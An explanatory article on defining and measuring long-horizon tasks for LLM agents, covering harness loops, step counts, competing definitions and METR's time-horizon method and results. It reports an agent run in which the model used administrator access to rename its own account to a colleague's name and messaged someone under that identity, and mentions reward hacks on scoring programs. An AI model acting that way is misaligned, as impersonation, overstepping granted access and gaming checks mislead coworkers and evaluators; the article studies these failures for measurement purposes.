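# Long-horizon tasks for LLM agents: how to define them and measure performance on them

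## LLM agents and how a long run unfolds

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. On its own it can discuss a code repository but cannot open one. An LLM agent combines the model with software that lets it act. The model outputs a request to run a command, search the web or edit a file, and the software carries out the request and returns the result. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the work is complete or something stops the run. Software companies offer such agents as programmers, and researchers have set others to run a simulated vending business or do machine-learning research under a time limit. These tasks take many actions that depend on one another. People in the field call them "long-horizon", though different authors use the term for different properties of a task. Measuring performance on them requires first knowing what happens in a run and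 what can be counted.

The software around the model is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It builds the text the model receives, runs the tools, stores state and determines when to stop. Papers differ on whether the harness is part of the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define an agent as a model plus a harness. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in the survey *The Horizon Gap*, treat the two separately because they suspect that the harness often limits how long a task the pair can finish. The wider definition is more practical, since models are never seen acting without some harness, but the suspicion is well founded. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same office tasks under two harnesses, and it completed 8.6% of the tasks with one and 4.0% with the other. The weaker harness handed web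 browsing to a separate browsing agent, which often used up its allowance and then failed to resume where it had stopped.

### The basic cycle

A run begins when the harness gives the model a goal in ordinary language, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model writes a plan, or just a first step, and makes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to run a command, search, edit or perform some other external operation. The harness runs the tool and appends the result to the text so far. The model then receives this longer text, revises its plan if the new result contradicts it, and makes another call. At some point it should check whether it has reached the goal. It then continues or stops.

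The harness enforces little of this planning, revising and checking, which happen only if the model does them in the text it writes. In the loop that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents for its coding agent, the harness checks whether the model's latest output contains a tool call. If it does, the harness runs the tool and calls the model again. If it doesn't, the session ends and that output is the final answer. The developer can also cap the number of rounds or the money spent. Some harnesses give more help. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a tool in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for recording and updating a plan. Even so, a model can end a run under either harness without having verified anything.

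The model retains nothing of the conversation between calls. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for a similar coding agent, describes the usual remedy, which is to send the model the whole history on every call, including the user's message and all earlier tool calls with their results. The input therefore keeps growing. Its length is counted in tokens, the whole numbers that stand for words or fragments of words in the model's vocabulary. If each exchange adds about *k* tokens, the *n*th call carries roughly *nk* of them, and a run of *n* calls sends about *n*²*k*/2 in total. Bolin confirms that the traffic grows quadratically in Codex, but the server can reuse its earlier computation on the unchanged beginning of the text, so that the computation needed to run the model grows only linearly.

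A model's context window also limits how many tokens it can use in one call, counting both input and output. When a conversation nears this limit, the harness compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. This lets a run continue far longer than the window would otherwise allow, but some detail is lost. Anthropic warns that the summary may not preserve specific instructions from early in the conversation.

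### Turns, steps and tool calls

A small task from the same documentation shows how the units differ. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", and the session runs as follows.

| Turn | What the model does | Tool calls | Steps of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests; three fail | 1 | Find out what fails |
| 2 | Reads the source file and the test file | 2 | Find the cause |
| 3 | Edits the source file and runs the tests again; all pass | 2 | Repair the fault; confirm the repair |
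| 4 | Reports the fix in a sentence | 0 | None |

A turn is one exchange in which the model receives input and produces output, so this job took four turns. It took five tool calls, because a model can request several in one turn. A step is a unit of work that the task itself requires, whoever does it. The table has four steps, but they do not match the four turns, because the third turn contains two steps and the last contains none. Anthropic does not divide the job into steps, and the division is a matter of judgement. Someone else could reasonably count reading each file as a separate step, or treat the repair and its confirmation as one. Turns and tool calls can be counted directly from a log, but counting steps requires a person or another program to analyse the task.

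Published sources do not always use these terms as defined above. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from a user's request to the agent's closing message, so the job above would be one turn, and a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls. GitHub counts exactly one model call per pass through the loop, which matches Anthropic's count of four. Xu and colleagues define the "number of steps" they report for each model as its total number of model calls, so their steps are turns in the sense above. A limit of 50 turns in one system and a limit of 50 steps in another may therefore be the same or differ a hundredfold.

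The choice of limit can also change the result. With a cap of two turns, the session in the table would have ended before the edit. With a cap of three, the file would have been repaired and all the tests would pass, but the harness would have returned an error because the model had no turn left to report.

### One run in full

A run's trajectory is the full record of its actions, observations and changes of state, in order. Xu and colleagues released one that shows how far the different measures can diverge. Their benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates a small software firm with its own websites for code, documents, project tracking and chat. Language models play the agent's coworkers, each with a name, a job and a list of projects. The agent works through OpenHands, a harness that provides a command shell, a Python session and a web browser. The model in this run was Amazon's Nova Pro, and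 Wang and colleagues have reconstructed its actions from the log.

In this simple task, the agent must ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat for the location of a code repository, then clone the repository (copy it to its own machine) and start a server. It is logged into the chat as an administrator. Its second action in the browser opens the administration page for user accounts, and seven actions later it has changed both the name and username on its own account to "Alex Turner". The staff directory now lists two people with that name. The agent guesses an address for the repository, guesses another for the company wiki and tries two web searches, all without success. It then starts a private chat with someone else, Mike Chen, greets him as "Alex" and asks for the address of the repository. After that, each time the harness prompts it to continue, it replies that it is waiting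 for Alex Turner. It does this 81 times before the run ends. By then it has not cloned the repository or started a server, and its account still has the false name.

Xu and colleagues mention such an episode in their paper as an example of an agent inventing a shortcut, but they say it renamed "another user". The log shows that the agent renamed itself. They explain that the agent could not find the right person in the chat, which also does not quite fit the log, where the agent had reached the administration page by its second browser action. Wang and colleagues trace the failure to that point, when the agent chose to alter the directory although it could have searched it.

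Most of the individual steps, such as opening a settings page, guessing an address or waiting for a reply, are ones a competent worker might take. The problem is how the steps connect, and that the model did not check its report against the results it received. Those results contained the evidence it needed, since the directory displayed the duplicate name and the message header displayed the wrong recipient, but the loop did not require the model to compare them with its report. How common this pattern is and which loop designs interrupt it are questions for the study of planning and repair.

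The length of this run depends on what is counted. It lasted 22 minutes, and its log holds 201 events, of which 98 are actions by the agent. Of those actions, 81 were turns spent waiting and 17 were something else. The run made two lasting changes outside the agent, an account with a false name and a message to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues regard these two changes as what matters. That is surely right for whoever has to clean up afterwards, since returning the agent to an earlier state would leave the false name in the directory. For whoever pays for the model calls, the waiting matters too, because each of the 81 identical replies was another call with the earlier history in its input.

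None of these figures describes the task. Somebody who knew the office would look up Alex, ask the question, clone the repository and start the server, which is at most four steps. Xu and colleagues did not have the resources to test human professionals on their tasks, so we don't know how many minutes that would take. Their best-performing model averaged about 27 calls per task across the whole benchmark. The Nova Pro run was more than three times as long and achieved nothing, so its length mostly reflects the agent being stuck.

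The run's length also partly reflects the harness. Under the rule Anthropic documents, a reply without a tool call ends the session. If the waiting messages contained no tool calls, as Wang and colleagues' account suggests, the same behaviour under that rule would have produced a run of 18 turns that failed just as completely.

### What rests on these measurements

Claims about how much work people can hand over to agents are usually presented to the public as a length of time. The best known come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and measures tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people paid to attempt the tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, but a "2-hour task" means two hours for someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer.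 A manager who took a "2-hour task" to mean two hours of her own team's work would expect too much of the agent, because people who already know the project would finish the same task sooner.

Forecasts use the same numbers. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March a new model was already estimated at 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and she judged her forecast much too conservative. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test set has few very long tasks and the human times for many of them are guesses.

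Others doubt that such numbers apply to ordinary work at all. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the METR-scale estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios reflect several differences, because Naam derives the METR-scale estimates from the models' scores on a broader index of capability, and benchmark tasks are tidier than a company's research. They still suggest how much the results can depend on which tasks someone chose and how they timed them.

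These measurements also inform judgements of risk. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses the results of such tests as evidence on whether AI could accelerate AI research, and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Chen and colleagues raise the more everyday concern of how to oversee an agent that runs for a long time with no human watching every step. An obvious precaution is to limit how long it may run. In the case of the renamed account, a limit of 20 turns would have removed about four fifths of the run but prevented neither of the agent's two external changes, because it had made both before it began to wait.

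## What makes a task long-horizon

The agent that renamed its own account took 98 actions on a task that needs about four. The field has no settled definition that determines whether this was a long task, because of the actions taken, or a short one, because of the actions needed. According to the survey *Towards Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), researchers still lack a shared definition even of a long-horizon agent. The survey proposes defining one by its ability to plan far ahead, recover from its mistakes and change strategy as it goes. Most other work treats long-horizon as a property of the task. At least four definitions of that kind are in use, and they classify some ordinary tasks differently.

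### Four definitions

The simplest definition counts steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines a long-horizon task as one that "requires a large number of steps", and its length as the number of steps needed to complete it. Its example is an agent booking a flight. The agent checks each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, then applies any discounts and chooses. Each step retrieves some information and combines it with what the agent already has. In the paper's experiments, length is the number of turns multiplied by the number of steps per turn, so one turn of a hundred steps is as long as a hundred turns of one step each. Chen and colleagues use nearly the same definition, the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions with the environment between the start and completion. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*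 isolates this quantity in its experiments by keeping the decision rules identical and varying only how many actions a task requires. Applying a step-based definition takes judgement about how to divide a task into steps and how many steps count as "large".

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark that covers web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. The paper defines a task's intrinsic horizon, H\*, as "the minimum number of effective actions required by an optimal policy", where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. An expert's demonstration, a solver program or a formal specification can establish H\*. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H\* of 8, starting with a search and a price filter and ending at the checkout. This number stays the same however many attempts an agent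 makes.

They pair H\* with a second metric, compositional depth, which is the number of nested sub-goals or conditional branches:

*s* = the maximum, over all paths *p* through the task, of the number of decision nodes on *p*

In the paper's example, a task of the form "if A, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has *s* = 3, and a purely sequential task has *s* = 1. These values are hard to get from the formula, because the first task contains one decision and the second contains none. In the experiments, *s* instead means the number of subtasks combined into one task, so three unrelated errands have *s* = 3. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* announces three metrics but defines only these two, and its project page shows no third. Only H\* can serve as a definition, and it depends on what counts as an action. The project page's sample task begins with buying the cheapest red item and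 has a listed H\* of 1. That may be a placeholder, but it is odd given the eight actions for the headphones.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human to complete. Each task is meant to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could "trivially split into independent pieces", so METR doesn't count work as long if many people or many parallel AI calls could easily share it. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, an essay by one of the researchers behind METR's measure, gives the example that a ten-hour task should not break trivially into ten one-hour tasks. Human time is a proxy for difficulty and a poor guide to how long an agent will run. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, in large part because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and looking fewer things up. The essay therefore warns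 against treating human time as proportional to an agent's steps.

Wang, Wen and colleagues define long-horizon tasks without a step count. They call a task long-horizon if success or failure "materially depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies, or recovering across repeated interactions". There is good reason to avoid a step count, because it would not sensibly rank benchmarks that stress different components of length. Runs of a simulated vending business can exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple, while RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, sets a time budget of up to eight hours. However, their definition gives a yes or no where the others give a number, and "materially" leaves borderline cases to judgement.

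### Required and realized horizon

A task's required horizon is the least work a competent agent would need to complete it, while its realized horizon is the work a particular run used. Wang, Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails repeatedly and uses eighty operations on a task that requires twenty.

An agent can use eighty operations on a task that requires only twenty, either because it is unreliable throughout or because it gets stuck once. If each attempt at an operation succeeds a quarter of the time and the agent retries until it works, twenty operations take 20 / 0.25 = 80 attempts on average. An agent that gets nineteen operations right the first time, then fails sixty times at the last before succeeding, also uses eighty. Either run shows only that eighty operations are enough to complete the task. A failed run doesn't show that its length is enough, and it can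 be shorter than the required horizon because an agent may give up or announce success too early.

Wang, Wen and colleagues divide the realized horizon into loop iterations, tool calls, tokens, clock time, changes made outside the agent, participating agents and sessions. Papers often report a benchmark's length in these units. In *UltraHorizon*, where agents have to discover hidden rules, runs at the heaviest setting average more than 200,000 tokens and 400 tool calls, compared with 35,000 tokens and 60 calls at the standard setting. These figures depend on the agents tested as well as the benchmark. A better agent might find the same rules in half the calls, which would make the unchanged benchmark look half as long.

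Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, tried to estimate how many turns a task requires. They told agents in a command-line terminal how many turns they had, stopped them at that limit, and recorded the smallest limit under which either of two models passed. Among automatically generated tasks from existing datasets, 94% of those the agents could solve needed no more than three turns. In many of them, the agent issued every command in its first turn and never read any output.

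A time budget can mislead in the same way, because giving an agent 24 hours doesn't make something a 24-hour task. The agents in *Infrathon* (2026) spend hours improving the performance of software that trains and runs AI models. Of the runs on individual software modules that ended with a positive score, 93.3% had reached 90% of their final performance by the halfway point, compared with 64.2% on whole systems. The agents evidently made more use of the time on whole systems.

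People can also mistake a long transcript for a sign of long context. Chen and colleagues separate three properties: long-horizon describes the task, long-context describes the model and the size of its context window, and long-term memory describes a system in which information from one step or session is still available at a later one. These properties can vary independently. A model with a short window can work through a long task if the harness compacts the history often enough. A model with a very large window may start every session with no memory of earlier ones, and an assistant can remember a user's preferences for years without ever facing a long task. Running time is also a separate property. A program that checks a web page every hour for a month runs for a long time, but each check needs almost nothing from the one before.

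### Five hard cases

All four definitions would probably count a week of programming on an unfamiliar system as long, but they differ on the cases in the table. METR uses the maths problems, the haystack and the debugging to explain its rule, and Wang, Bai and colleagues use the fifty failed actions to explain theirs. The other classifications follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Case | Many steps (Sinha and colleagues) | High H\* (Wang, Bai and colleagues) | Human time, hard to split (METR) | Depends on state, dependencies or recovery (Wang, Wen and colleagues) |
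|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems | Long | Long | Not long: a one-hour task done 1,000 times | Not long |
| A needle in a ten-million-word haystack | Depends on the tools | Short if a search finds it, otherwise unclear | Not long | Not long |
| Fifty actions spent failing at a simple task | Not long | Not long | Not long | Not long, if one judges the task and not the run |
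| Debugging where each fix reveals a new fault | Long, with enough faults | Unclear | Long, if it takes people long | Long |
| One very long proof, written in one turn | Long | Short, if writing it is one action | Long, if it takes people long | Not long |

The bundle of maths problems takes a thousand hours, about half a working year, and a huge number of steps. It also has a high H\*, because Wang, Bai and colleagues combine independent tasks by adding up their horizons and allowing something extra for switching between them. METR's verdict seems right for anyone who can hand the problems out, but an agent may receive the bundle undivided. One of HORIZON's web tasks has three unrelated parts: reporting what customers think of a brush from Sephora, the total of the latest cancelled order and the total of the latest pending order. In one recorded failure, the agent went looking for Sephora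 on the first part and tried the same dead address three times while both questions about orders were still unanswered. A harness that sent the three questions separately would have confined the failure to the first. Whether somebody has split the work therefore matters for the agent, and the step-counting definitions take this into account, unlike METR's.

METR's condition would also exclude the task Sinha and colleagues use for their experiments. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words, and has to keep a running sum of the numbers for the words it is shown. They report that GPT-5 could execute over 2,100 steps in a single turn. But 21 people could do the same work by summing the numbers for a hundred words each and then adding up their totals. The experiment is still a useful measure of whether a model can keep going without making a mistake, but it isn't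 evidence about long tasks in METR's sense.

Suppose the task is to find one passage in ten million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 670 hours to read the whole text, so human time alone would rank this search with major engineering projects. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, noted that AI systems could already retrieve information quickly from texts that take most people days to read. The indivisibility condition keeps METR's measure from giving the search such an absurd ranking. H\* depends on what information the optimal policy has. With the passage's location, it can open the right page and finish in an action or two, but if it lacks the location and no search term will find the passage, it has to read everything. A model whose context window held the whole text could do that in one call, in which case the task tests long context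 and hardly involves an agent.

The same gap in H\* matters more for debugging. Suppose a program has ten faults, each hidden until the one before it is fixed. A policy that already knew the program perfectly could correct all ten in one edit and run the tests once, while one that had to discover the faults would need about ten rounds of editing and testing. Wang, Bai and colleagues don't specify which policy is "optimal", though their suggestion that an oracle solver can establish H\* points towards the first. On that reading, debugging, METR's model example of a long task, would count as short.

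Huang and colleagues repair this by using two quantities. Work, W\*, is the fewest lines of commands and file content that complete the task when the state of the environment is known. Depth, D\*, is the number of turns needed when it isn't:

D\* = min over strategies π of ( max over starting states *e* of *n*(π, *e*) )

Here *n*(π, *e*) is the number of turns strategy π takes to succeed from starting state *e*. The starting states vary in everything the instructions leave open, such as software versions, default settings and the contents of files. D\* is the number of turns the best strategy needs in the worst case. The ten-fault program has a W\* of about ten lines and a D\* of about ten turns, provided the agent could not have foreseen the errors. Otherwise, it could write a script that handles each one as it appears. D\* is the best available version of the idea behind H\*, but it covers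 only terminal work and gives some odd results. For example, turns spent reading long output count towards D\*, so a haystack that an agent has to read screen by screen counts as deep, though METR would call it short.

**The fifty failed actions** are the easiest case, as long as one counts the steps the task needs and ignores the steps the agent took. Only Wang, Wen and colleagues' definition needs care, because the outcome of such a run does depend on whether the agent recovers from its repeated mistakes. Some tasks require any agent to recover, for instance when a robot's gripper drops things at random, but a simple task requires it only because the agent is bad at the task. Applying the definition to what a competent agent would need removes the problem.

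The definitions do disagree about the proof. It may contain thousands of inferences that depend on one another, and Sinha and colleagues would count all of them. Cotra suggests that a mathematician's year-long struggle with a hard conjecture may be one of the few genuine year-long tasks. But a model that writes the whole proof in one turn has performed a single action, so it doesn't meet Wang, Wen and colleagues' requirement that the task unfold "across repeated interactions". Proving the same theorem would count as a long-horizon task under their definition if the model submitted the proof lemma by lemma to a checking program and revised whatever the program rejected.

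Whether the definition should include the one-turn version depends on what the definition is for. Researchers studying how agents handle long runs lose little by excluding it, since the environment returns no results and the harness does almost nothing. But it should be included when estimating how much intellectual work AI can take over.

### How far a long task can be split

METR's condition depends on the word "trivially", and Cotra argues that work gets easier to split as it gets longer. An hour of debugging one failing test can't be usefully divided, because each action depends on everything before it. A simple browser game that takes eight hours splits awkwardly, because the graphics and game logic constantly affect each other. A month of work on an online shop splits fairly well into parts such as the checkout and the inventory panel, and people nearly always can and should divide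 projects that take several years of labour. She compares a typical large software project to a school maths test with 100 questions, which is really 100 tasks of 30 seconds each.

If this were completely true, an agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents acting as managers and dividing up the work. Cotra thinks it probably won't fully work. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that people can complete without understanding the whole might itself take two months. "Trivially" therefore seems best read as counting the work of dividing a task and recombining the results as part of the task. A colleague of hers proposes measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need. The two have been very similar for METR's tasks, which run up to perhaps 20 hours, but she expects they could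 soon diverge.

METR (2026) notes that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most of the months-long tasks people do require collaboration. A self-contained, indivisible task that takes one person several months is unusual. The definition works best for tasks that take hours, where METR has used it, and is harder to apply to the months-long tasks that the boldest forecasts are about.

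*Infrathon* directly tests whether six optimization tasks benefit from a single continuous run. Each model received the same total computing time in three forms: one run of 12 or 24 hours, two runs of half that length, or four runs of a quarter of that length, with the best result counting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three of them. Because the short runs each start from nothing instead of dividing the work, the comparison is more relevant to whether the outcome depends on retaining state than to METR's condition. Six tasks is a small sample, but the difference between the models on three of them suggests that the benefit of an unbroken run depends on the model as well as the task.

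### One definition for every domain?

Different domains can share one definition of a long-horizon task. Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that no single, universal definition is sufficient, because agents controlling robots can break down after a few actions, while web agents cope with a similar number, and web tasks often have longer chains of dependency across pages and forms. But these differences concern where agents fail. Swimmers and cyclists use the same definition of distance, although a kilometre is a long swim and a short bicycle ride. Wang, Bai and colleagues themselves apply H\* to all four of their domains, and suggest that a 60% success rate at an H\* of 15 on the web might tentatively be compared with 60% at an H\* of 8 for a robot arm.

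The better argument for their conclusion is that the units differ between domains. One robot action moves a gripper, one web action clicks a button, and one terminal action can be a script full of loops. In research, the natural unit may be an intermediate conclusion rather than an action. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark of 102 research questions that require both text and images, breaks each question into the intermediate conclusions its answer depends on, 1,231 in total or about twelve per question. The mean dependency depth is 10.4, so the typical question is close to a single chain. Ten linked conclusions are not comparable to ten clicks. Human time does provide a common unit, but METR expects agents' time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so an hour-long task in one field may be far harder for an agent than an hour-long task in another.

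A shared definition in words therefore seems achievable, but a shared scale does not. The wording of Wang, Wen and colleagues is the best starting point because it identifies what makes the debugging hard and excludes the haystack. It needs two additions. The first is to judge a task by what a competent agent would need, which deals with the fifty failed actions. The second, which comes from METR, is that the dependence should remain under any easy division of the work. The definition then excludes the one-turn proof by stipulation. Any statement of a task's length still has to name its unit and domain, such as eight actions on a shopping site, ten turns in a terminal or two hours of a newcomer's time.

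## Human completion time and the time horizon

METR measures a task's length by the time a newcomer takes to complete it, which works for a three-second choice as well as a month-long project. It uses these times to give each agent a single score, the 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because ordinary benchmarks offer no good way to compare models of very different ability. A test hard enough to challenge a 2025 model can't measure the ability of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which would fail all of it.

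### Choosing and timing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six were single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and their main purpose was to measure models released before 2023. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, where every task has a rating of eight hours. A program scores each task automatically. These five examples show the range:

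| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any functions | 8 hours |

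To find these times, METR pays skilled contractors to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The 2025 paper used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, although the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty, and it limits the influence of one very slow worker.

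METR leaves failed attempts out of the mean human completion time. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so METR discards almost half of the times. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the agents' time horizons rose by 28–47%.

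RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, and human attempts determine what score counts as a pass. For some other tasks, METR has no time from a successful human attempt, either because nobody tried the task or because everybody failed. A researcher then estimates the length, sometimes after consulting an expert. The 2025 suite had 21 such tasks.

### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, where staff choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts a separate, larger set of test tasks, up to a limit on tokens and time. Because the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, it attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues made eight runs per task, and METR has more recently described making six.

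METR scores every run as a pass or a fail, with no partial credit. Many tasks have only two outcomes, and where a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass threshold at human level. For HCAST, the threshold is the target score the human contractors were trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

An agent can also pass a task without doing the work by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which METR calls a reward hack. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR also checks that the agent had enough tokens to finish. The roughly one thousand runs could in theory finish in a day, but tasks and infrastructure break, so an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

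### Fitting the curve

METR now has a length for every task and a success rate for the agent on each one. It fits a curve to these points:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the predicted probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and the logarithms are natural. The fit determines two numbers for each agent, the 50% time horizon *h* and the slope β. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half. The slope sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve assumes that difficulty for an agent rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, though Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes.

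The best values of *h* and β are those that make the observed results most probable. In METR's account of the model, this means maximising a weighted sum over all the tasks:

Σ *w* (*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)), with *w* = 1 / √(family size)

*S* is the share of runs on a task that the agent passed. The sum falls sharply if the curve gives a high probability of success on a task the agent always fails, or a low probability on one it always passes.

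METR applies the weight *w* because many tasks resemble one another. It sorts its roughly 230 tasks into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of a quarter, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR fits each agent separately, so testing a new model doesn't change the older models' horizons.

Until 3 March 2026, the calculation also penalized large values of β, which made all the curves slightly too flat. METR now describes the penalty as a mistake. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older models.

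A hierarchical bootstrap then gives a confidence interval for the horizon. It samples task families with replacement, does the same for the tasks within each family and the runs within each task, and fits the curve again. This is repeated thousands of times, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. Sampling whole families first prevents similar tasks from being counted as independent evidence.

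These intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. But Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are correlated across models. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate of horizons than in any particular model's horizon.

### A worked example

The same curve can give a horizon for any success rate. Rearranging the formula to solve for *t* gives

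*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For *p* = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 and the answer is *h*. For *p* = 0.8 the bracket equals a quarter. An agent with *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6 therefore has an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) = 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. These values are close to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. The whole curve looks like this:

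| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 121 hours | 20% |

The agent's success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer. It falls by only ten percentage points when task length doubles from 12 to 24 hours, and raising it from 50% to 80% requires tasks a tenth as long. The last row is pure extrapolation, because METR's suite at the time had no task longer than 30 hours.

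Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability. If β were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 3.8 hours, more than three times as long. The models in the 2025 paper had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. The 80% horizon is also important for deciding what to delegate, since few people would delegate tasks that an agent fails half the time.

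Even an 80% success rate is too low for many purposes. Putting *p* = 0.99 into the formula gives a horizon of 20 seconds for the agent above. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

### What the number does not mean

A 12-hour horizon describes task difficulty by how long a person would need, not how long the agent works. An agent that succeeds is usually much faster than a person. METR's scoring counts a failed run as one failure, however long it lasted. METR does not report how long agents take, because this varies so much with the company serving the model and with the setup.

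The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on an individual task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. Someone delegating a particular task would benefit from repeated attempts only if the task were in the mixed group, and can't tell from the average which group it belongs to.

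The time horizon also depends on whose completion times are used. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix a small set of real issues in METR's own code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times. If the same ratios held more widely, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of a maintainer's work.

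METR's tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, and agents do worse on messier tasks. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't show that an agent can do a day's work in any given job.

### Results up to May 2026

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, which they added in a later revision of the paper, reached 110 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

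They extended the line to tasks that take humans one month (167 working hours). Richard Ngo had argued in 2023 that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would be better than humans at writing large applications and founding startups. The line reached one month around mid-2029. But o3 was already above the long-run trend, and a line fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025 gave a 50% chance of reaching one month by the end of 2027. They had little confidence in this faster trend because it was based on only seven leading models.

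Later results have favoured it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53 others. It also moved the tests to Inspect, an open-source evaluation program from the UK AI Security Institute, which made little difference to the results. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, with the following effect on the doubling time:

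| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using the original estimates for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With the new task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although most of the models were the same. Estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The choice of tasks therefore accounts for part of the apparent acceleration, but horizons had also been growing faster since 2024 on the old suite.

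The number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest models' time horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people successfully completing only five of those 31 tasks, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

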